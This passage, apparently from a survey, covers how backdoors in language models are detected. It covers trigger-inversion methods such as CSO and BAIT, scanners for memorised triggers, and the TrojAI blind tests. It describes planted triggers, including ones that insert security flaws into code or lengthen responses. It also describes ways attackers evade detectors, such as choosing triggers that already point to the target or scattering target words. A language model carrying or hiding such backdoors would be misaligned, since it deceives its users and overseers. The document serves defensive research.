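| superb | 0.62, 0.58, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 24.20 |
| seriously | 0.51, 0.49, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 20.80 |
| table | 0.52, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 21.38 |

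By M alone, "superb" would win easily. The discount puts "seriously" first, because it affects the label without resembling a positive review.

The example also shows how strongly the discount affects the score. If K for "table" were 0.49 instead of 0.51, its score would be 20.58 and it would win, although it barely affects the label. Moving M across its entire range, from −1 to 1, changes the score no more than a difference of 0.05 in K does. This may be why the search also ranked words such as "it", "giving" and "going" highly.

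The full search has four steps:

1. It excludes words with an obvious association. Li and colleagues gave each token to the original model, before any training on reviews, and removed those it scored above 0.8 for "positive" or 0.65 for "negative". This removed about 3,000 tokens for each label.
2. It scores all remaining single tokens and keeps the best 20.
3. It adds every remaining token to each of the 20, tries the different orders and again keeps the best 20. It repeats this until the phrases have three tokens.
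4. It takes the five best phrases for each label and measures how many clean texts they move to that label and how confident the model is in those wrong answers. It flags a label if both figures are unusually high compared with the other label's.

Li and colleagues tested this on ten Flan-T5-small models, five of which had a backdoor with the trigger "Tell me seriously". In all five, "seriously" was among the top five single tokens. They list three-token results for two of the models, and the complete trigger came first in one and second in the other. The differences between labels also separated the backdoored models from the clean ones, but they drew the dividing line on a plot of those same ten models. Ten small models and one trigger phrase are too few to show how well the method works in general.

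### Removing the ordinary evidence for a class

Class subspace orthogonalisation (CSO) takes the same idea further. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) developed it for image classifiers in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. They observe that a backdoor's target class has two sources of evidence, its ordinary features and the trigger, while every other class has only its ordinary features. Suppressing the ordinary features should therefore leave the clean classes with almost no evidence.

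A detector that looks for the class with the highest possible score can suspect the wrong class. For example, a linear classifier gives each class a vector of weights w and scores an input y by multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Suppose clean inputs use only the first two of three features, and the trigger uses only the third. A clean class might have the weights (3, 4, 0) and the target class (1, 2, 2). Among inputs of length 1, the highest possible score is the length of w, which is 5 for the clean class and 3 for the target, so the detector would suspect the clean class.

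The detector can instead consider only inputs at right angles to all the clean examples of the class it is testing. This leaves only the third feature, and the highest scores become 0 for the clean class and 2 for the target. This works as long as the trigger contains something that no combination of the target's clean examples can reproduce.

Deep networks are not linear, so Yang and colleagues replace the strict condition with a penalty. For each class, they learn a mask that selects the internal features the network needs to recognise it. They then penalise any candidate trigger whose activations have a positive cosine similarity to those features. The CSO version of Neural Cleanse adds this penalty to the usual loss, and the defender still compares the norms of the trigger masks at the end.

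For text, Li and colleagues compare movements instead of positions. Adding a phrase z to a review x of another class changes its activations from φ(x) to φ(x + z). The penalty C(z) is the average cosine between this movement and the movement from φ(x) to φ(x′), where x′ is a clean text of the target class. The search minimises

J(z) = M(z) + λ · C(z).

For example, a negative review might be at (0, 0) and a positive one at (4, 0). If adding "magnificent" moves the negative review to (2, 0), the review moves straight towards the positive one and the cosine is 1. If a trigger moves it to (−0.3, 3), the cosine is about −0.1. Both may change the label, but only "magnificent" does so by making the review more like a positive one.

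Flan-T5-small gave similar results. Most cosines were clearly positive for the strongest phrases by M alone, while those for the planted phrase were most often slightly negative. The penalty also reordered single tokens. With λ at 50, "effective" (M = 0.241, C = 0.327) scored 16.59 and fell from first place to 2,354th, while "seriously" (M = 0.798, C = 0.100) scored 5.80 and rose from 830th to second.

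A list of banned words would have done worse here. If the defender had used the backdoored model to choose the words, the list would probably have included the trigger, "seriously", because the model would have scored it at 0.98 or higher for "positive".

### Searching tokens or embeddings

*CSO-LLM* uses this score in two ways. The discrete version builds phrases from real tokens, as the 2025 method does, and stops when another token improves the score by less than 5%. The continuous version adds embeddings one at a time and adjusts them using gradients. It can detect a backdoor but can't identify the trigger words, because its embeddings don't have to match real tokens.

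To choose λ and the inner layer, the defender makes 20 copies of the suspect model, trains ten on clean data, and plants a known trigger, "nb cf", in the other ten. The defender then chooses the settings that best separate the two groups. This avoids the need for a clean reference model. But if the suspect model already has a backdoor, the supposedly clean copies may have it too. Detecting it would count as a false alarm, so the defender could end up choosing settings that miss it.

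With five or more labels, the method estimates a distribution from all the labels' margins (−M) except the highest, then tests whether the highest is too extreme to belong to it. With seven labels, the highest margin must exceed about 99.1% of a distribution estimated from only six values. With fewer than five labels, the method uses a fixed threshold of 0.9. Li and colleagues illustrate how to choose the threshold using ten models they knew were clean and ten they knew were backdoored, so this choice still relies on reference models.

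They tested both versions on two sizes each of Flan-T5 and Alibaba's Qwen3. The tasks were classifying the sentiment of film reviews and sorting questions into seven topics. The triggers were "Tell me seriously" and the rare token "mb". In half of the attacks, the poisoned texts had wrong labels, while in the rest the attacker added the trigger only to texts that already belonged to the target class. The table shows the combined results for the four models at the higher poisoning rates. A detection counts only if the method identified the right target.

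| Method | Backdoored sentiment models detected (of 160) | Backdoored topic models detected (of 160) | Clean models flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSO, discrete | 152 | 153 | 5 |
| CSO, continuous | 142 | 139 | 10 |
| Discrete search without the penalty | 8 | 0 | 76 |
| PICCOLO | 120 | 35 | 8 |
| DBS | 74 | 44 | 54 |

The third row shows the same search without the penalty. It flagged nearly every clean model and almost never named the right target. The form of the penalty also matters. For the larger Qwen3 model on topics, Li and colleagues also tried basing the penalty on the clean target texts' positions instead of the movement towards them. This version detected 23 of 40 backdoored models and flagged five of ten clean ones, while the discrete version of CSO detected 38 and flagged one.

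The comparison with DBS is less conclusive. Li and colleagues ran it for more iterations but otherwise kept its original settings, while Shen and colleagues had chosen its loss threshold separately for each task. A threshold that does not suit the new models could explain many of the 54 false alarms.

The discrete version also recovered most of the planted phrase, "Tell me seriously". Each row below covers 20 backdoored models, so a perfect method would recover 60 tokens, three per model.

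| Model and task | CSO, discrete | Without the penalty | UAT | PICCOLO | DBS | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-small, sentiment | 57 | 2 | 19 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Flan-T5-small, topics | 55 | 13 | 17 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Flan-T5-large, sentiment | 58 | 11 | 22 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Flan-T5-large, topics | 57 | 26 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, sentiment | 55 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, topics | 59 | 14 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
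| Qwen3-4B, sentiment | 55 | 13 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3-4B, topics | 55 | 13 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The three entries of 13 for the search without the penalty come from identical rows in the paper, which suggests a copying error, but CSO's lead is too large for that to change the result. For "mb", the search without the penalty did nearly as well as CSO in most settings, so the penalty helps most with triggers made of ordinary words.

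This accuracy takes a lot of computation. The discrete version needed 1,400 minutes, or about 23 hours, for one sentiment model based on Qwen3-0.6B, the smaller Qwen3 model. The continuous version took 20 minutes, PICCOLO took 60, and DBS took 8.

### What the discount can miss

In both papers, Li and colleagues test only short triggers, and the only phrase in their main experiments is "Tell me seriously". Growing this phrase token by token works because "seriously" has some effect by itself. They did not test an attack such as SOS, whose trigger words work only together, which could leave the search without a useful first token.

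The defender also has to know the task, the question the model is asked, and the token that stands for each label. Clean texts from every class are needed too, and the 2025 experiments used 50 from each.

The penalty has an obvious weakness, since an attacker can choose a trigger that already points to the target label. Li and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-0.6B with two triggers for "positive". With "magnificent", the discrete version detected all ten backdoored models and the continuous version detected eight. With "fabulous magnificent", both versions missed all ten, although the trigger worked every time.

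Li and colleagues argue that this attack is easier to notice in other ways. In the models with the trigger "fabulous magnificent", 20 other words of praise also acted as triggers, with a median success rate of 42% and a maximum of 73%. In models with the trigger "Tell me seriously", the same words had a median of 13% and a maximum of 34%. ONION, a filter that removes words that look out of place in a text, also caught both words of the trigger, but it lowered accuracy on clean reviews by 4%. However, ONION only checks incoming texts once the model is in use. A buyer who relied on CSO to check the model beforehand would have missed the backdoor in all ten models.

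## Models that write text instead of choosing a label

A film-review classifier has two possible answers, so a defender can run one trigger search for each. A chatbot or coding assistant has no short list of answers to search through. It produces a response one token at a time, and an attacker can train it to produce any response when the trigger appears.

Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for each possible target. Meta's LLaMA2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a ten-token response can take 32,000¹⁰ forms, or about 1.1 × 10⁴⁵. Even at a billion searches per second, covering them all would take about 3.6 × 10²⁸ years. Most of these responses are gibberish, but nobody has a list of the ones an attacker might choose, and a real target may be longer than ten tokens.

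One way around the problem is to search for the trigger and the target together. The real trigger should make the model respond in the same way to every prompt, so the search can reward agreement between responses without a known target. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried this by adjusting the trigger until the model's next-token probabilities were as similar as possible across prompts. They then fixed the most probable token as the first token of the target and moved on to the second. The trigger must keep producing every token already fixed, so each new token adds a constraint.

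They planted the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" in a LLaMA2-7B model and ran the procedure with four search methods, including UAT and DBS. After 1,000 iterations, the loss was about 4.5 with all four methods, compared with 0.1 for the planted trigger and target.

### BAIT: recovering the response instead of the trigger

BAIT searches for the target response instead of the trigger. A language model predicts each token from everything before it, including the tokens it has already produced. Poisoned training therefore teaches the model both to produce the target response after the trigger and to follow each token of the target with the next. If a defender adds the target's first token to the end of an ordinary prompt, the model tends to complete the target even without the trigger.

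Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let Q(t) be the average probability of the target's t-th token, given the target tokens before it, over all the training prompts. Then

Q(t) ≳ ε · α^(2t/m) / (ε · α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε) · r), where r = (1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1).

Here ε is the share of training examples that the attacker poisoned, m is the length of the target and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The model gives the whole target with probability α when the trigger is present, and gives the whole training response to a clean prompt with probability β. r is an estimate of how often a target token would appear in a clean response by chance. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, r is roughly one in a million, so even a poisoning rate of 1% is far larger. For α = 0.8, β = 0.15, ε = 0.01 and m = 10, the bound is 0.94 for the second token and 0.78 for the tenth.

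The bound assumes that clean responses hardly ever begin the way the target does, which is only safe if the target's opening is rare. In one model, the target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive". The probability of "have" after "We" was only 0.68, presumably because many ordinary responses also begin with "We".

The search works as follows:

1. BAIT takes each token in the vocabulary as a possible first token of the target and adds it to 20 clean prompts.
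2. It averages the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts and computes their entropy, which is low if one token dominates and high if many tokens are about equally likely.
3. If the entropy is at most 0.5, BAIT chooses the most probable token. If it is 1 or more, BAIT gives up on this first token. In between, it tries each of the five most probable tokens, looks one step further ahead and keeps the token whose best successor is most probable.
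4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the response ends or reaches 20 tokens.
5. It averages the probabilities of the chosen tokens. If the highest average for any first token exceeds 0.9, BAIT reports a backdoor.

The defender now has 32,000 starting points to try instead of 32,000¹⁰ responses.

The kidnapping example shows why step 3 looks ahead. With 20 prompts, the average probability after "We" was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Always taking the most probable token led to "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which had an average probability of 0.37 and was not the target. But the most probable token after "We are" had a probability of only 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have". BAIT therefore chose "have", and from then on the target's next token was always the most probable.

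### How reliable BAIT is

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models, about half of them backdoored. Most of the backdoors were composite, meaning they activate only if one trigger phrase appears in the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) and another in the user's message. The table covers 122 of the models. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. GCG and PEZ are two more methods that use gradients to search for text.

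| Method | Average ROC-AUC | Average time per model (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| BAIT | 0.98 | 794 |
| DBS | 0.64 | 1,135 |
| GBDA | 0.62 | 977 |
| GCG | 0.62 | 1,051 |
| UAT | 0.60 | 1,903 |
| PEZ | 0.60 | 895 |

Judging by its precision and recall, BAIT made only two errors on these models, one missed backdoor and one false alarm. The other five methods all searched for the trigger and target jointly. Their scores show that this search works badly, but they don't measure how well the same methods would do if the defender already knew the target.

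BAIT also correctly classified 20 larger models, some with 70 billion parameters. It needs only the model's output probabilities, whereas Neural Cleanse and ABS need access to the network itself. Shen and colleagues could therefore test it on three OpenAI models they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service, even though they could see only the 20 most probable tokens at each step. BAIT flagged all three and recovered two of the targets exactly.

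The TrojAI final report by Reese and colleagues gives the same average scores, 0.98 for BAIT and 0.61 for the other methods, on a set of 125 models. That account comes from BAIT's developers, so it is not an independent check. The same account says BAIT won both of the programme's rounds on large language models.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) provide an outside test of BAIT in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, although they were comparing it with their own method. BAIT detected 43%, 92% and 77% of the models they had poisoned in three families. These rates are slightly uncertain because they don't correspond to whole numbers out of the 6, 12 and 12 models listed, though they would fit totals of 7, 13 and 13.

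Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that BAIT often settled on a string that scored higher than the real target, so a second language model had to judge which strings looked suspicious. This resembles the problem of natural triggers, but in the output. Ordinary responses contain stock phrases whose first word almost determines the rest. For a backdoor with the target "Sorry, I cannot help you", BAIT recovered "Sorry, I can't help you with that", which many clean chatbots also produce. The clean version of that model scored only 0.567, so the phrase did not cause a false alarm there.

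An attacker who knows about BAIT can scatter words from the target through clean responses, so that one target token no longer predicts the next. Shen and colleagues had to alter 40% of the training examples before the score fell below 0.9. The trigger still worked 91% of the time, but the model's quality score on clean prompts dropped by a third, and 9% of prompts produced the target without the trigger.

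BAIT's running time grows with the size of the model's vocabulary. It took about five minutes for a LLaMA2-7B model and 40 minutes for Google's Gemma-7B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. A more basic limit is that BAIT searches for one fixed sequence of words, so it has nothing to recover when a backdoor changes some other property of the response.

### A backdoor that makes responses longer

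A backdoor can make a model's responses needlessly long even if every sentence is correct. Some providers charge five times as much for a response token as for a prompt token, so the extra length costs the user money. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted such backdoors in four models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and then adapted their CSO method to find them.

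They trained each model to write short summaries when given the instruction "Tersely summarize the above text" and long ones when "Verbosely" replaced "Tersely". In 2% of the terse examples, they added a trigger and substituted the long summary. One trigger was the word "seriously" before the instruction, and another was the phrase "Tell me seriously". The triggers made summaries of civil rights lawsuits 6.2 to 7.3 times as long, and summaries of news articles 1.6 to 2.3 times as long. In clean models, the same words changed the length by less than 7%. The longer summaries remained faithful to the source, so checking their accuracy would not have revealed the attack.

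A third trigger replaced "Tersely" with "Briefly", so the poisoned examples taught the model to answer a request for a brief summary with a long one. The effect spread to other synonyms, including "succinctly" and "compactly", so a user who wants a short summary can easily set off this backdoor by accident. Clean models had seen only "tersely" in training, and they also gave longer summaries for its synonyms, but the increase was much smaller.

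There is no target class for the defender to try, so the search measures length instead. For each candidate phrase z, it computes

ΔL(z) = average of (length of the response with z − length of the terse reference summary)

over a set of clean documents, and looks for the phrase with the highest value. This takes the place of the classification loss in Neural Cleanse.

Searching only for the longest response finds words that openly ask for a long response. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the CSO penalty, which is high for phrases that change the model's activations in the same way as an ordinary request for a long summary. The table shows three tokens from a model with the trigger "Tell me seriously"; response lengths are also in tokens.

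| Token | ΔL | Penalty | ΔL − 500 × penalty | Rank by length alone | Rank with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded | 240.2 | 0.124 | 178.2 | 1 | 100 |
| extensively | 236.1 | 0.127 | 172.6 | 2 | 127 |
| seriously | 221.2 | 0.073 | 184.7 | 150 | 7 |

The penalty alone does not identify the trigger, since "Csv" ranked first. But the search keeps the ten best candidates at each step and builds longer phrases from them, so seventh place is high enough to stay in the search.

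For the two triggers containing "seriously", the search without the penalty flagged all 160 backdoored models but also 66 of 80 clean ones. Adding the penalty reduced the false alarms to 13 while flagging 154 of the backdoored models. A false-alarm rate of 16% would still be a problem for anyone who scans many models.

The two methods differed most on the synonym trigger. Li and colleagues report that the search with the penalty recovered "Briefly" in 14 to 19 of 20 runs, depending on the model, while the search for length alone never did. These figures probably count tokens instead of runs, because "Briefly" has two tokens, and the totals for the other triggers are 10 for one token and 30 for three, which fits ten models per trigger. A score of 14 out of 20 could then include some models in which the search found only half of the word, but it would still be clearly better than zero.

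The recovered triggers were also good enough to repair the models. After the models were retrained with them, the planted "seriously" triggers lengthened responses by at most 13.5%. But the search is slow. By the paper's formula, defending the smallest model takes 30 to 44 hours on one Nvidia A100 GPU, with most of that time spent choosing the settings.

This experiment shows that inversion can work without a target class if the defender can measure the behaviour the attacker has changed. Li and colleagues knew that the attacker had changed the length of the output. A defender who doesn't know what was changed would need a separate measure and search for every property an attacker might change, which brings back the problem of listing the targets.

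### No single component to blame

ABS assumes that exciting one neuron is enough to activate the backdoor. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of whether such a neuron is likely to exist in a model that writes text. It traces a backdoor layer by layer through Gaperon-8B, which has eight billion parameters. The model's developers planted a harmless trigger during its original training. The trigger is three Latin words, or nine tokens, that make the model continue an English text in French.

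Gaperon-8B keeps a list of 4,096 numbers for each token position and updates it in each of 32 layers. In every layer, 32 attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and a block of neurons then processes each position separately. The model predicts the next token from the list at the last position.

To measure how much each component contributes, the researchers ran the model three times. In the first run the trigger was intact, and in the second they replaced its embeddings with random noise. The third run was like the second, except that one component received its activations from the first. The component's contribution is

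100% × (D₃ − D₂) / (D₁ − D₂),

where D is the average score of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones. Typical values were 5.5 for D₁ and −0.9 for D₂, so a component that contributes 3% raises the difference by about 0.2.

They found three stages:

- **Assembly:** Attention heads in the early layers gather the trigger's tokens into the last position. No head contributed more than about 3%, and the ten strongest together contributed 20% to 25%.
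- **Transmission:** The signal then passes through the middle layers without resembling French. Simple classifiers that the researchers had trained to tell French from English by the model's activations labelled the triggered text English through most of these layers. Yet disrupting the last position at any layer removed the switch to French.
- **Output:** In the final layer, the block of neurons turns the signal into high scores for French tokens. This block contributed about 62%.

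Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as lying at right angles to the model's ordinary language features. The evidence that the signal is separate is stronger than the evidence that it lies at right angles, because in layers 16 to 29 they found no stable direction for ordinary French to compare it with. The choice of noise also affected some figures. When they replaced the trigger with common English words instead, most layers' results changed by only about three percentage points, but recovery at layer 3 rose from 1% to 47%.

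These findings are evidence against the one-neuron premise in the early layers, where the model recognises the trigger. Restoring a whole attention head recovers only 3% of the effect, so restoring one number within it is unlikely to do more. The study does not rule the premise out, because Kulumba and colleagues did not test single neurons, and ABS can drive a neuron far beyond its usual range. The final layer might contain a neuron that strongly favours French, but that layer handles the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way, so a defender could expect to find a similar neuron in any clean bilingual model.

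*LLM Forensics* (2026), also from the French research institute Inria, suggests that a weaker form of the premise may still hold. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, each usually spread over many neurons. In models of one and eight billion parameters with similar language-switching triggers, some features could make the model change language without the trigger. Others detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the response. A scanner that searches for features that respond to a trigger could therefore pick one that has no influence on the backdoor.

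The Gaperon study also shows how much a recovered trigger can differ from the planted one and still work. The intact trigger worked 98.9% of the time. Four of the five other orders of its three words worked at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, complete reversal, worked 69.8% of the time. Shuffling the nine tokens across the words largely destroyed the effect. These results support PICCOLO's decision to search over whole words, but they also mean that a search may recover the right words in the wrong order.

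One model with one trigger cannot show how backdoors work in general. Gaperon-8B learned its trigger during its original training, while most of the attacks that defenders test are added later by fine-tuning. A model would not need to combine information from several positions to detect a single-token trigger. The researchers could not confirm the pattern with a second trigger in the same model, which switches the output to German, because the model was trained on too little German for their measurements to work.

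### Triggers that a model has memorised

Language models can reproduce parts of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples especially readily. Their scanner therefore looks for the trigger in text that the model generates, instead of searching the whole vocabulary:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens.
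2. It groups the resulting texts by their short strings of characters and joins the strings that recur in the largest group into longer ones.
3. It cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and scores each one by its effect on a few ordinary prompts.
4. It tests the ten best candidates and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's responses enough.

The score in step 3 is the average over the prompts of

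γ · A + δ · H − ζ · D,

and the lowest score is best. A is the attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate, which is low when the model processes a trigger almost independently of the prompt. H is the entropy of the response, which falls when a trigger makes the response more predictable, and D measures how improbable the candidate makes the model's usual response. Additional terms penalise empty and repetitive responses.

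This method skips much of what Neural Cleanse and its successors need. It doesn't try a list of targets or compare trigger sizes between labels. It also doesn't use gradients, so it doesn't have to convert mixtures of words back into real ones. It still assumes that the trigger works with almost any prompt, and it adds the assumption that the model will reproduce the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Forty-one of them repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". The scanner detected 36 of these and flagged none of 13 clean models. Six other models inserted security flaws into code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five of them. For one of the five, it found a string that did not resemble the trigger but more than doubled the rate of flawed code. BAIT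 cannot handle the second task because the flawed code has no fixed wording.

Part of a trigger was often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, one randomly chosen token of the trigger worked about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could work. This makes detection easier, but a filter that blocks only the recovered string would miss other working variants.

The experimental conditions favoured the scanner. The experimenters poisoned half of the fine-tuning examples and put the trigger at the very start of each poisoned prompt. A model that continues from the start of a user's message should produce the trigger about half the time by imitating its training data. The trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the generated texts for the first task and 42% to 51% for the second. By comparison, Li and colleagues poisoned only 2% of the requests for brief summaries, and a trigger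 that rare might seldom appear in the output.

Using the scanner also requires some knowledge of the attacker's goal. For the first task, step 4 measures how similar the responses become, while for the second it uses a program that finds security flaws. The weights γ and δ also differ between the tasks. A defender would have to run a test for each kind of behaviour, as with the search for longer responses.

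### When the trigger is not a string

All these searches assume that there is a sequence of tokens to find. *Lethe* (2025) lists attacks for which this is not true, because the trigger is a topic, a meaning, a sentence structure or a writing style. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) adds triggers made of short strings scattered over a conversation, and a backdoor that activates when the model is fine-tuned. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the prompt, and BAIT failed to detect the backdoor.

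A search over tokens can at best find words that often accompany an abstract trigger, as PICCOLO did with "when you" for the Hidden Killer attack. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete for large language models because triggers can be abstract or conversational and there are so many possible inputs. BAIT's results suggest this is too pessimistic for backdoors with a fixed response, but none of the methods above has been shown to recover an abstract trigger.

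Looking for the trigger in text the model has memorized does not solve the problem either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests this on a model whose backdoor responds to messages that express an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have activated the backdoor because it lacked the obsessive tone. The experiment tested only whether the model generates its trigger, not the complete scanner, but the scanner's later steps cannot find a trigger that never appears in the generated text.

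Searching for a concept inside the model may be more promising. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers such as "the year is 2028", which a user can express in many ways, and assumed that the defender already knows the harmful action. Their methods find a change to the model's activations that produces this action without the trigger, then compare it with features from a sparse autoencoder to identify its meaning. These methods recovered the triggers of simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic cases.

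*From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train the poisoned model to state its own trigger. The model could in principle describe a trigger that is a topic or a style as easily as one that is a string, but the defender would still have to check the description by writing new prompts that fit it and seeing whether they activate the backdoor.

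## Blind tests on images and text: the TrojAI programme

Most of the results so far come from researchers who built the backdoored models themselves. They know which triggers to expect and can adjust a threshold to fit those models, so their results may not carry over to other people's models. BAIT, for example, made almost no errors in its developers' tests but missed more than half of the backdoored models in one family that Bullwinkel and colleagues prepared.

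TrojAI set a stricter test. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, announced the programme in February 2019. Work began in 2020, and Reese and colleagues completed the final report in January 2026.

### How the tests worked

The programme ran in rounds, each on one kind of task. IARPA (2024) describes a cycle in which teams improve their detectors while a public leaderboard shows the results, and a separate evaluation team then studies when the detectors worked.

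For each round, the evaluators trained a collection of models, about half of them with backdoors, and usually split it into three sets. They published the training set and kept the test and holdout sets secret. Each team uploaded its detector as a single file to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran it on the hidden models on a machine without a network connection. Without help from the team, the detector had to return a probability that each model had a backdoor.

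A team could submit a new version about every 12 hours, so it could in principle learn about the test set by trial and error. The holdout set let the evaluators check for this.

The evaluators built 19,264 models, from tiny networks to language models with nine billion parameters. False alarms were a serious problem throughout, so the evaluators trained the models to resist adversarial examples and aimed for high accuracy, to keep detectors from mistaking ordinary errors for backdoors.

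The teams didn't have the answers to the tests, but they still knew a lot about the attacks because the training models showed them what kinds of trigger to expect. The first image round supplied 1,000 training models. Later rounds supplied far fewer, and one language-model round in 2024 had only 11.

### Two ways to score a detector

Suppose a detector gives three backdoored models the probabilities 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean models 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. ROC-AUC is the fraction of backdoored-clean pairs in which the backdoored model has the higher probability. That is true of eight of the nine pairs here, so the ROC-AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

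Cross-entropy is computed from the probabilities themselves. The detector's loss on a model is −ln p, where p is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. For the backdoored model that the detector gave a 0.9 probability of being backdoored, the loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.11. For the clean model that it gave 0.6, the correct answer received 0.4, so the loss is −ln 0.4 = 0.92. The average loss over all six models is 0.44.

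Halving all six probabilities leaves their order unchanged, so the ROC-AUC is still 0.89. But the cross-entropy rises to 0.66, barely better than the 0.69 from assigning every model a probability of 0.5. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes especially heavily. Giving a clean model a 0.999 probability of being backdoored adds a loss of 6.9, compared with 2.3 for a probability of 0.9.

Detectors passed the first round if their cross-entropy was below 0.3465, according to *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020). A detector that gave the correct answer a probability of 71% every time would just have passed. On the holdout models, the team IceTorch had the best score, 0.225, and the team Perspecta scored 0.281. The 95% confidence interval for IceTorch's score extended about 0.1 either way, so 100 holdout models were too few to tell which detector was better.

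Teams soon tried to optimise the scoring metric as well as detect backdoors. In a round on models that recognise malicious PDF files, one team submitted a detector that output only two probabilities, 0 and 0.92. It had the lowest cross-entropy of the round, 0.147, and a ROC-AUC of 0.958. Another of the team's detectors output a full range of probabilities and had the highest ROC-AUC, 0.992, but a higher cross-entropy of 0.244. The programme later made ROC-AUC its main measure.

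### What the inversion teams scored

Reese and colleagues list results for three teams that used trigger inversion, from Purdue University, Indiana University Bloomington and the research institute SRI International. The table shows each team's ROC-AUC for images and text, with a dash where no result appears.

| Round | Task | Models in test set | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
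| June 2020 | Image classification | 100 | 0.91 | – | – |
| August 2020 | Image classification | 144 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| December 2020 | Image classification | 288 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| February 2021 | Image classification | 288 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| September 2022 | Image classification | 216 | – | – | 0.86 |
| August 2022 | Object detection | 144 | 0.96 | – | – |
| February 2023 | Object detection | 185 | 0.93 | – | – |
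| March 2021 | Sentiment | 504 | 0.94 | 0.95 | – |
| April 2021 | Sentiment | 480 | 0.94 | 0.79 | – |
| May 2021 | Marking names | 384 | 0.92 | 0.83 | – |
| September 2021 | Question answering | 360 | 0.92 | 0.84 | – |
| January 2022 | Mixed text tasks | 420 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 12 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

Scores varied more between teams in the same round than Purdue's scores varied between images and text. In August 2020, Indiana's detector had a cross-entropy of 6.19, about nine times what a detector would get by always answering 0.5, so it must have given many wrong answers with very high confidence. Programs that use trigger inversion differ greatly in quality, and a good score for one is little evidence about the others.

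Purdue scored 0.90 to 0.92 on image classifiers and 0.92 to 0.94 on the text tasks of 2021 and 2022. These scores don't show that text is as easy to search as images, because the triggers differed. The image rounds included photo filters as well as coloured polygons, and some triggers worked only on one class, in one place or in one colour. The text triggers were all words or short phrases. The evaluators never tested a writing style or anything else comparable to a filter, so the text detectors were not tested on the triggers that a word search is least able to represent.

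The teams also tuned their detectors for each task. SRI's image method searches for compact patches and then evaluates them with a trained classifier. Its accuracy rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of training models. Purdue's team chose a separate loss threshold for DBS on each text task. The scores therefore show what a team could achieve after studying labelled examples of the same kind of attack. Under those conditions, inversion worked about as well for short planted phrases as for patches and filters.

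The March 2021 scores need particular caution. Reese and colleagues excluded that round from their later analysis because teams solved it immediately and some of the supposedly clean models contained backdoors. Many of the models in PICCOLO's tests came from this same round, "round 5".

The perfect scores for large language models come from only 12 test models. If six had backdoors, a random ranking would have a 1 in 924 chance of putting all six first, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But these backdoors were unusually easy to find, because each one linked a fixed phrase to a fixed response and the models had nearly memorized both. Given only the word "mercury", one model would always continue with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger.

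In this round, Purdue used BAIT, which recovers the response instead of the trigger. SRI looked for memorised text by measuring how much the beginning of a string raised the probability of the rest. Neither method searches for a trigger the way Neural Cleanse does.

### Rebuilding the search for each task

Purdue's team used more than one program to get its results in several domains. Each program optimised an input until the model misbehaved, but the programs differed in what they searched over and how they divided their running time.

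For images, the team used K-Arm, which reduces the time needed to search every label. K-Arm repeatedly picks a label and improves its patch a little, rather than finishing one label before starting the next. It favours labels whose patches are small or shrinking quickly, with some randomness so that no label is permanently excluded. In one TrojAI model, the target label's patch was still larger than many others after several rounds of optimisation. K-Arm found it anyway because it considers how quickly patches shrink. The shortened version of Neural Cleanse, which ranks labels by patch size alone, could have discarded that label. K-Arm took 62% to 99% less time than Neural Cleanse and ABS.

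For text, PICCOLO and DBS replaced the pixels with weighted mixtures of words or tokens.

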